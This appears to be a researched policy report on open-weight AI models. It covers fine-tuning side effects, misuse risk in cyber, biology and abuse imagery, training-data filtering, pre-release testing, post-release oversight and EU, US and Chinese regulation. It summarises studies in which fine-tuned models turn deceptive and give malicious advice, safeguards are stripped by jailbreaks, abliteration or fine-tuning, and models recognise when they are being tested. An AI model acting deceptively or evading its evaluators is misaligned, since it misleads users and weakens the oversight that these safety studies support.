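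Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the new dataset. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes two such effects. The first is weakened refusals, where a model complies with harmful requests it used to decline. People can cause this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident after fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even with LoRA. The second is emergent misalignment, a broader change where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

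*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues first demonstrated emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code didn't do this. Neither did models trained on insecure code when the prompts presented it as teaching material, so the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect.

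Evidence conflicts on how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families and sizes. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open-weight models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights and found it consistently in only two. They required the effect to appear in repeated training runs, a stricter standard that may explain part of the disagreement. In their tests, larger models were more susceptible.

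Schreiber and Goldstein argue that stopping training earlier can prevent emergent misalignment. In a second experiment, with medical data, early stopping kept untruthfulness from spreading to other subjects in 67% of cases, so it is useful but doesn't always work.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules and found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. They also found that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The same dataset may therefore be safer with one base model than with another. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training affects a model's behaviour so widely.

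A family's letters or an artist's drawings have little in common with insecure code, so for people with such data, weakened refusals are probably the more realistic risk. But a community that fine-tunes a chatbot on its traditional remedies, some of them dangerous, might be training it on something closer to the bad examples in these experiments.

### Tests of a real correction

None of the five language-model studies of bias described above ran every test needed to show that a correction worked and did no harm elsewhere:

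| Study | Groups outside the training data | New kind of question | General ability | Safety behaviour | Control for fine-tuning itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czolgowski and Iyasele | Yes | Yes, a new topic | No | No | No |
| Salimian and colleagues | No | No, the same templates | Yes | No | No |
| Görge and colleagues | No, gender only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kazi and colleagues | Yes | Yes, another benchmark | No | No | No |
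| Marcuzzi and colleagues | No, gender only | Yes, another task | Yes | No | Yes |

If an association of older people finds that a chatbot writes about old age mainly as illness and fine-tunes it on members' stories, the association should compare three models: the original, a copy fine-tuned on the stories, and a copy fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary writing. Any improvement that both copies share can't be due to what the stories say about old age. Training each copy several times with different random seeds would show how much of the difference between them is due to chance.

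The association should then test groups that weren't in its dataset, such as teenagers, disabled people and older people in other countries. It should report each group's result separately and identify the worst one, because a large change for Chinese groups wasn't visible in Bielik's average. If the chatbot now writes well about retired teachers in Ohio but worse about retired farmers in Sichuan, training it on more stories from Ohio won't fix the decline.

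New questions should differ from the training examples in form as well as wording. The association could ask for job references or summaries of medical notes, changing only the person's age each time. It should also read some of the answers. In one of Kazi's tests, the language model BERT chose the stereotype less than 10% of the time, but only because it picked an irrelevant option 74% of the time.

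To test general ability, the association can use ordinary questions and reading tasks like those the chatbot will face. Fine-tuning can reduce this ability substantially. Llama 3.1 8B's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, fell from 60.0% to 54.6% after training on Görge's debiased data. Training on ordinary text instead lowered it to 53.6%, so fine-tuning itself seems to have caused most of the loss.

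Safety tests need three kinds of prompt. Harmful requests show whether refusals have weakened. Sensitive but legitimate requests, such as a question about medicine doses for a frail parent, show whether the model now refuses too much. Open-ended questions unrelated to the stories may reveal emergent misalignment. The association should run all three on several checkpoints, because an early one may have learned enough from the stories without developing the unwanted changes.

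## How much does openness add to the risk of misuse?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, but users who have downloaded a model's weights can also remove its safeguards deliberately. A criminal may therefore get help from an open-weight model that a closed one would refuse to give. But criminals also have search engines, older software and closed models whose safeguards sometimes fail. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. Current evidence suggests that open models add substantially to the risk of cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery, while their effect on the risk of biological weapons is still poorly measured.

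### How to estimate marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method that computer-security specialists use to analyse threats. The analyst takes one type of misuse at a time and works through these questions:

1. What is the threat? Who would misuse the model, with what resources, and to do what?
2. How much of this harm happens already, without open models?
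3. What defences already exist, such as spam filters or criminal laws?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to the harm?
5. How easily can society defend itself against the added harm, perhaps using AI?

The analyst should also state how uncertain the answers are and what they assume.

How much openness adds to the risk of misuse depends on what the open model is compared with. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if a web search finds the same explanation. It may add more compared with a closed model that refuses to answer, but only to the extent that the refusals work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe.

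They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they couldn't show that open models made society less safe. Several of the paper's authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. The questions are neutral, but people can misuse the results by treating a lack of evidence for added risk as evidence that there is none. That inference is especially weak when few people have looked.

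### Cyberattacks

In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, some of them free, and the team knew of no case in which a criminal had succeeded with an open model. Defenders could use the same models to check their own code. The judgement assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

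Models have since become much better at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic initially limited the model to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks by itself. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past those of the Claude models.

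Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed these tests, but government testers found similar weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described tests of how far open models trail closed ones. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in cybersecurity. It then matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results and compared their release dates. It also ran the models in a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

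Other groups have made similar estimates with different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* covers a 291-task study by Lyptus Research. Epoch AI has also estimated the gap in general ability.

| Source | What the testers measured | How far open models trailed |
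|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber ability, in internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 months (GLM-5.2), longer for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Several cyber benchmarks combined | About 4 months (GLM-5.2) |
| The Decoder, 2026 | 291 cyber tasks | About 5.7 months |
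| Barry, October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

The gap is less than a year by every estimate, but the estimates are too rough to show whether it is still shrinking. AISI considers its network result weaker evidence than its results on short tasks, because the network test used only a few simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 was still weaker than Mythos Preview, even though both can build complete attacks.

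Lyptus found that the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. If open models trail the best closed models by 5.7 months, they can handle tasks about half as long.

Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if the gap between them and closed models stays the same. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open-weight Chinese model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held, while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

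The delay gives defenders time to prepare. A software company can use the best closed model to search its code for flaws, write fixes and send them to users before a comparable open model appears. This works best if attackers can't use the closed model in the meantime, either because the developer limits access, as Anthropic did, or because the model's safeguards stop them.

However, a fix protects people only after they install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 used them to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from someone who opened a malicious web page. Mozilla already knew about these flaws, so finding them earlier wouldn't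 have helped without faster delivery. A delay of several months therefore helps a company that updates its software within days much more than it helps a hospital with equipment it can rarely update.

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that governments no longer believe they can keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals. That seems right in the long run, but defenders found 10,000 vulnerabilities during Mythos Preview's limited release, which shows that even a temporary restriction can be useful.

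Price also affects the risk of misuse. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The lower price helps attackers try more targets, but it also helps volunteers who maintain free software check more of their code.

The marginal risk from open models is clearly higher than it was in 2024. None of these studies counted real attacks that succeeded because the attacker had an open model, so the size of the increase in actual harm is unknown.

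### Biological weapons

The main biological worry is that a model could help someone with little training make a dangerous virus or toxin. Much of the relevant information is already public. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models didn't significantly improve people's access to information about biological attacks compared with the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, because an attacker also needs materials and practical skill.

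Leading models now outperform experts on some written tests about laboratory procedures, but these tests don't show whether a beginner can follow a model's advice at the bench, notice a mistake and recover from it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial that examined this with 153 novices in a real laboratory, the largest public trial of its kind. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results.

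This is good evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could quickly turn beginners into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. If AI raised the share of people who could complete a task from 10% to 20%, a trial with 153 people, split evenly between working with and without AI, would have only about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The trial also can't show what models released since then can do. A newer model might explain mistakes better or guide someone through a longer procedure, and only a new trial could measure that. The trial didn't test how much AI helps people with laboratory training, who might benefit more because they can recognise good advice.

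Estimating how much openness adds to the risk also requires comparing open models with closed ones. In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored the answers for detail but not for correctness. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks that had both harmless and harmful uses.

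A person seeking such help can therefore get more answers from some open models, but it is unclear how much those answers would help in a laboratory. Since a successful attack could kill very many people, even a small increase in its probability would matter. Defence is also slower than in cybersecurity, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than updating a browser.

### Sexual abuse imagery

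The evidence of harm is much more direct for non-consensual sexual images. People already made these with photo-editing software before open image models existed, and by 2020 an automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless found a considerable marginal risk from open models, because people without technical skills could now produce realistic images of a particular person on an ordinary computer. Developers of closed models can block such requests. By early 2024, several real cases had already involved open models.

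The best current figures on AI-generated child sexual abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such abuse material online and works to get it removed. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, reports containing realistic AI-generated material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025. Analysts identified 8,029 criminal AI-generated images and videos in the 2025 reports. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and 65% of those showed the most severe category of abuse. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

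These figures depend partly on where analysts search and what the public reports. They also leave out most of what people keep on their own devices or share through encrypted apps. The true total is probably much higher, and it may be growing at a different rate from IWF's counts.

IWF doesn't publish how many images came from open or closed models. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice for offenders" and says offenders worry that company services could identify them. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 customised models on one hidden forum, including some that could depict identified victims. Making and privately running such models generally requires downloadable weights, so this is strong evidence that open models contribute to the harm, but it doesn't show what share of the images they account for.

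IWF also says the release of several open video models in 2025 may have contributed to the rise in videos. Analysts saw offenders adopt these models immediately, but IWF keeps no statistics on which tools produced which videos. Some closed services have also launched without adequate safeguards, so publishing fewer weights wouldn't solve the whole problem.

The marginal risk of a new image model depends on what it can do that older ones can't. Existing models will stay in circulation, so another that produces similar pictures adds little risk. The first open model to produce realistic video adds much more. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that anyone can stop general image models from spreading, but they think websites and police can act against abusive images and models built specifically to make them.

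### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Most safeguards train a finished model not to use some of the knowledge it contains. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) instead tried to prevent the model from learning it, by removing text related to biological threats from the training data. The paper then tested whether others could restore the missing knowledge.

Reading every document with a language model would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers filtered in two stages. They used an existing model to compile a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents. A simple program then searched the training data for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two, which cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small model, trained on 198,184 examples to distinguish threatening material from ordinary biology and other text, reviewed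 the rest. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the strictest version, the team skipped the small model's review and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in the shorter final stage. For another version, the team used the small model to review the flagged documents in the final stage and removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents, keeping nearly half of those the word search had flagged.

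The researchers tested the filtered models with harmless questions about topics related to biological threats. Many of the original multiple-choice questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version that never showed the model the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects outside biology didn't fall noticeably.

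The knowledge was also hard to restore to the filtered models. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models still had much less of the knowledge than the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous material. Ordinary users might therefore remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without meaning to.

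Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When a question came with a scientific summary containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences stopped every attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried. They point out that a person who can already find the right document may not gain much from the model. That is true for looking up a fact, but a model might still help someone combine facts from many documents.

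The models were also small and not very capable, and the tests measured knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering seems less promising against cyberattacks, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to write and repair software. Filtering is also harder for images, since a model can combine things it learned from separate harmless pictures.

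Only developers who control pretraining can use this method, so it is no help to people who fine-tune an existing model.

### Does publishing data and filters help attackers?

O'Brien and colleagues published their filters, filtered training data and models, so someone could compare the filtered data with the original public collection to see what the team removed. However, the removed text was already public. It would also be a poor guide to dangerous information because the strict filter removed so many documents (8.42%, or about 42 million in a collection of 500 million).

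A small, carefully selected set of dangerous documents would be more useful to an attacker. The 24,453 documents the team used to build its word list are available only to people who register. This is a sensible compromise, because outsiders can study the filter without getting the most concentrated material. The filters could also help people write poisoned documents that evade them, but attackers could still experiment if the filters were secret.

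Outsiders need details of how a developer filtered its training data to check whether the filter works. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. When a developer publishes its filter, auditors can check whether it misses dangerous documents in other languages or removes useful medical research. For most kinds of data, these benefits seem to outweigh the small amount of help that publication gives attackers. The exceptions are material that is illegal to share and material useful mainly to people planning harm.

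### Testing and delaying a release

A developer can also test what an attacker might turn a model into before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this for its open-weight model gpt-oss by altering versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" level at which the company requires stronger protections.

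OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model didn't reach that level. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability of open models but wouldn't substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

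This was a tougher test than checking whether the ordinary version refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI has more expertise and better training tools than most attackers, so its failure to reach the threshold was meaningful evidence at the time. But OpenAI also set the threshold and made the final decision. Attackers can keep working on a published model for years, with better techniques and tools than OpenAI had in 2025. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also says pre-release testing is getting harder because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

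If the results are worrying, the developer can keep the weights private or publish them later. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and its weights in November. A delay gives outside testers a chance to find problems while the developer can still fix them, but it does little good if nobody tests the model in that time. Waiting gives less protection when another company has already published an equally capable model.

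### The case for release

Open models help defenders as well as attackers. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and the company's chief cited this as an argument for openness. SaferAI replied that attackers adapt faster than defenders. Both can be right, since a well-prepared security team may benefit from the same model that makes a poorly protected business more vulnerable.

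Closed models can frustrate defenders because a request to find flaws in software may come from a security team or a criminal, and Kapoor and colleagues note that the two are hard to tell apart. A company that blocks all such requests also blocks legitimate work. If it instead gives a powerful model only to selected partners, smaller organisations, which may need the help most, have to wait.

Another argument for publishing weights is political. When a few companies control the best models, they decide what the models may say and who may use them. Open weights let people in other countries or with different values change those rules for their own use. Kapoor and colleagues add that a wider variety of models could reduce the damage when one has a serious flaw, because not every application would depend on it.

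Open weights spread this power only partially. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, which few users could have afforded. Users avoided that cost by downloading the weights, but they still depended on Meta for the next version and on a few companies for computer chips.

Despite its warnings, AISI lists privacy, stable access and collaboration among the benefits of open models, and its own researchers use these models to study safety. Answering the marginal-risk questions isn't enough to decide whether such benefits justify a particular release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no rule for weighing benefits against risks and doesn't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

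### How small increases add up

Critics can object that comparing each model with the previous one hides the total increase in risk. Suppose each new open model makes one kind of attack 5% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. Each developer can honestly say that its release adds little, but after 15 releases the success rate will have doubled. The second part of OpenAI's biology assessment has this weakness because it compared gpt-oss with open models that other companies had already published.

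A developer can't show that publishing a new model's weights adds no risk just by pointing to a closed model that can do the same things. If the closed model's safeguards usually work, publishing the weights gives attackers access they didn't have.

If an equally capable open model is already available, a developer that withholds its own may give up the benefits of release without making anyone much safer. It is therefore reasonable to judge a single release by comparing it with existing models, provided the comparison includes safeguards. Governments and the industry as a whole also need a fixed reference point, such as the abilities available to the public in 2024, to see how far total risk has risen.

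OpenAI's "High" threshold serves this purpose better than its comparison with other open models, because the threshold doesn't rise whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also recommends deciding in advance what would trigger a new assessment, because fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous after release. A new assessment can warn defenders and influence the next release, but the published weights will remain available.

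## Who can oversee an open model after release, and what does the law require?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its power to supervise how people use the model. Some of that power passes to companies that run the model for others, and the rest to anyone with a copy. The EU now regulates some open releases, the United States mostly does not regulate them, and China has proposed licences for some.

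### Control after release

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer chooses. The developer can therefore record requests, notice that someone seems to be planning an attack and suspend the account. If it finds a fault, it can change the model or its filters for every user at once. With an open-weight model, these powers depend on where the model runs:

| Action | Closed model | Open model at a hosting company | Open model on the user's own computer |
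|---|---|---|---|
| Record requests and look for misuse | Developer | Hosting company | Only the user |
| Suspend a user | Developer | Hosting company, but the user can go elsewhere | Nobody |
| Correct a fault | Developer, for everyone | Hosting company, for its customers | Only the user |
| Withdraw the model | Developer | Hosting company, for its customers | Nobody |
| Keep the same version for later tests | Developer | Hosting company | The user |

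A closed developer's control over access to its model lets it change the model unannounced and gives governments a way to cut off access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's latest models because of their hacking abilities. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes these controls, which the department had removed by then. A researcher who has downloaded a model can keep testing the same version, whatever the developer or a government later decides.

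Hosting companies matter most for overseeing the largest models. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte of memory, which requires at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Most people don't have that hardware, so they use a host that can log requests and suspend accounts. But a determined attacker can rent the GPUs instead. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that a professional team that has removed a model's safeguards can publish the altered version for people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

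Developers also have trouble checking what hosts do. Xu and colleagues measured how fast Apertus 1.5 70B ran at five hosting companies. They couldn't properly compare the quality of its answers because several hosts didn't offer the type of access most of their tests needed.

### Why patches rarely reach the copies

A file of weights doesn't update itself, as a browser usually does when its developer fixes a flaw. The model's developer can publish a corrected version but often doesn't know who has the old one, and many of those people have built something on it. Keeping the old version is often reasonable, because an adapter trained for it may work badly with the new weights, and a hospital that tested it would have to repeat its tests.

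A malicious user has no reason to install a patch that stops a model from writing malware. Unlike a browser update, such a patch protects other people rather than the person who installs it. Even if 99% of users installed it, the other 1% would probably include nearly everyone it was meant to stop.

A lasting patch is also hard to make. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code, but Zingg and colleagues find no equally simple and robust way to repair a language model. Light methods such as further safety training are easy to undo, an output filter works only while the person running the model leaves it on, and retraining is expensive. The framework cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading unlearning methods.

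Patches still help honest users. If a model gives wrong advice about medicine doses, most clinics that run it will want the correction, but the developer must be able to reach them.

### Gated downloads, licences and hosting platforms

People who download the final Apertus 1.5 models from Hugging Face must first accept an acceptable-use policy. The site records their agreement, and the project can then send them updates. But the models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone pass on copies, so someone who gets Apertus from a friend or another website may never see the policy or hear about a fault.

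The project didn't rely on this gate for safety. It used abliteration to remove the refusals from each release candidate, then tested what these versions could do and gave outside evaluators access to them. In ordinary tests, existing human-written jailbreaks worked on the released 8B model 31.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main defence against misuse of Apertus is the models' limited ability, not their safety training. Limited ability is a reasonable basis for releasing these models, but it would not justify releasing a much more capable successor.

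A licence can also forbid particular uses, but the developer has to discover a violation and enforce the terms. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, a use that Meta's licence prohibited. Licences probably work best on companies that have assets to lose and lawyers who read the terms. The restrictions can also get lost when people modify a model and upload it again.

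Sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope can remove a model or ask people to identify themselves before downloading it. The framework describes these sites, and the companies that run models for others, as the main remaining places for such checks. Removal works best when a model was made for abuse and few copies exist, but it does little about a general-purpose model that people have downloaded millions of times.

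Incident reporting has a similar gap. The developer of a closed model may find an attack in its own logs, but the developer of an open model learns of one only if a victim, a host or the police report it. The framework suggests looking for clues in the misuse of similar closed models, monitoring modified versions on public sites and sharing warnings between companies. According to the framework, none of these measures makes up for the missing logs, and nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model and causes harm with it.

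### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that offer a "general-purpose AI model" in the EU, including by putting it online for download. The European Commission's guidelines give a rough test: the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations. The rules for open models then work in four steps:

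1. Every provider of such a model has four basic duties. It must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.
2. An open model can escape the first two duties. Its licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute it, and the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use.
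3. The copyright policy and the data summary remain compulsory, because publishing weights doesn't show what the model was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright.
4. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though a provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate models below that level.

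A provider of a model with systemic risk must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. One reason these duties also apply to open models, according to the Act's preamble, is that the required measures may be harder to take after release.

The compute threshold is easy to estimate. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Apertus 1.5 70B trained on 15 trillion tokens for version 1.0 and about 2 trillion more for version 1.5, so the total is about

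6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (17 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 7.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

That is about 70% of the threshold. The measure is crude because a smaller, better-trained model can be more dangerous than a larger one, so the Commission's power to designate models matters.

A model can be called "open" on its download page and still not qualify for the exemption. The guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that restrict companies above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences don't qualify because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. A provider that charges for access to the model doesn't qualify either.

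The Commission's template for the data summary requires providers to state the types of data and their approximate size, the names of large public datasets, and whether they used licensed data, users' data or text from other models. For data copied from the web, they must list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer. Providers must also describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal material. A novelist could learn from the summary that a provider had copied a particular website, but would need the data itself to find out whether it had copied a particular chapter.

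The copyright policy must explain how the provider finds and obeys machine-readable notices from owners who don't want their work used for training. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, providers also promise not to bypass paywalls, to avoid known piracy sites and to give copyright holders a contact for complaints. The Apertus project removed pages from old copies of the web if their owners had since opted out. It publishes a data summary and a Code of Practice document, but doesn't claim that either satisfies the law.

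Someone who fine-tunes an open model can also become a provider, but only if they change the model substantially. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning Apertus 1.5 8B on 20,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take less than a millionth of the computing power used to train it.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, order a provider to withdraw or recall it, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall order for an open-weight model could take down the official download and deter the company's next release, but it couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded. The amendments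 the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk AI systems, not these duties.

### The United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Six months later President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the agency's review. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models.

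Export law also favours publication. In January 2025, shortly before Trump took office, the Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of the most powerful models' weights. The rule exempted weights that a developer had "published", meaning made available without limits on further sharing, because the department judged that the benefits of allowing this "currently outweigh the risks". *The Open Weight Paradox*, which quotes the exemption, criticises the rule as largely symbolic. The Trump administration abandoned the whole rule that May.

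According to Lawfare, the controls the United States imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 were its first on an AI model rather than on chips. They covered closed models. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware. The United States can restrict American companies, but acting alone has limits because foreign developers can offer their models to the same customers.

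Law professors and lobbyists are therefore arguing about a ban before any rule exists. In July 2026 more than 25 companies, including NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, published a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which compares open weights with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that the letter rejected a ban and that OpenAI signed it days later. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

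Congress could require tests without imposing a ban. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would make developers of the most advanced models submit them to a government testing programme before deployment.

Any restriction on publishing weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also said the government may regulate what code does if it shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would directly reduce it.

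Whether this protection extends to weights is unsettled. Nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code, which favours the government, but researchers do publish them so that others can examine and build on their results. Even if weights count as speech, the government would have a stronger case against publishing a model far ahead of any other than against publishing one that only matches a Chinese model already online.

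*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate because a government can stop chip shipments but can't stop the spread of model weights that thousands of people already have.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. According to the official announcement, in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), the additions cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, but exclude technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

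The commerce ministry explained how it would treat other cases to the state news agency's reporters Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. For a large model on the restricted list, the proposed treatment depends on how the company supplies it:

| How a Chinese company supplies the model abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Releases it as open source | Needs a licence, which would be automatic |
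| Installs it on a customer's servers abroad | Needs a licence |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Needs a licence, which could be automatic |
| Offers it through an API, a website or an app | Outside the controls |

The ministry says an automatic licence would let a company export almost as soon as it files the paperwork, but some exports would be banned. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, and from agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. It would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, while AI-assisted searches for software flaws would fall on the restricted list. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can both generate malicious code and search for flaws, so the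 effect on open releases will depend heavily on how officials classify such models.

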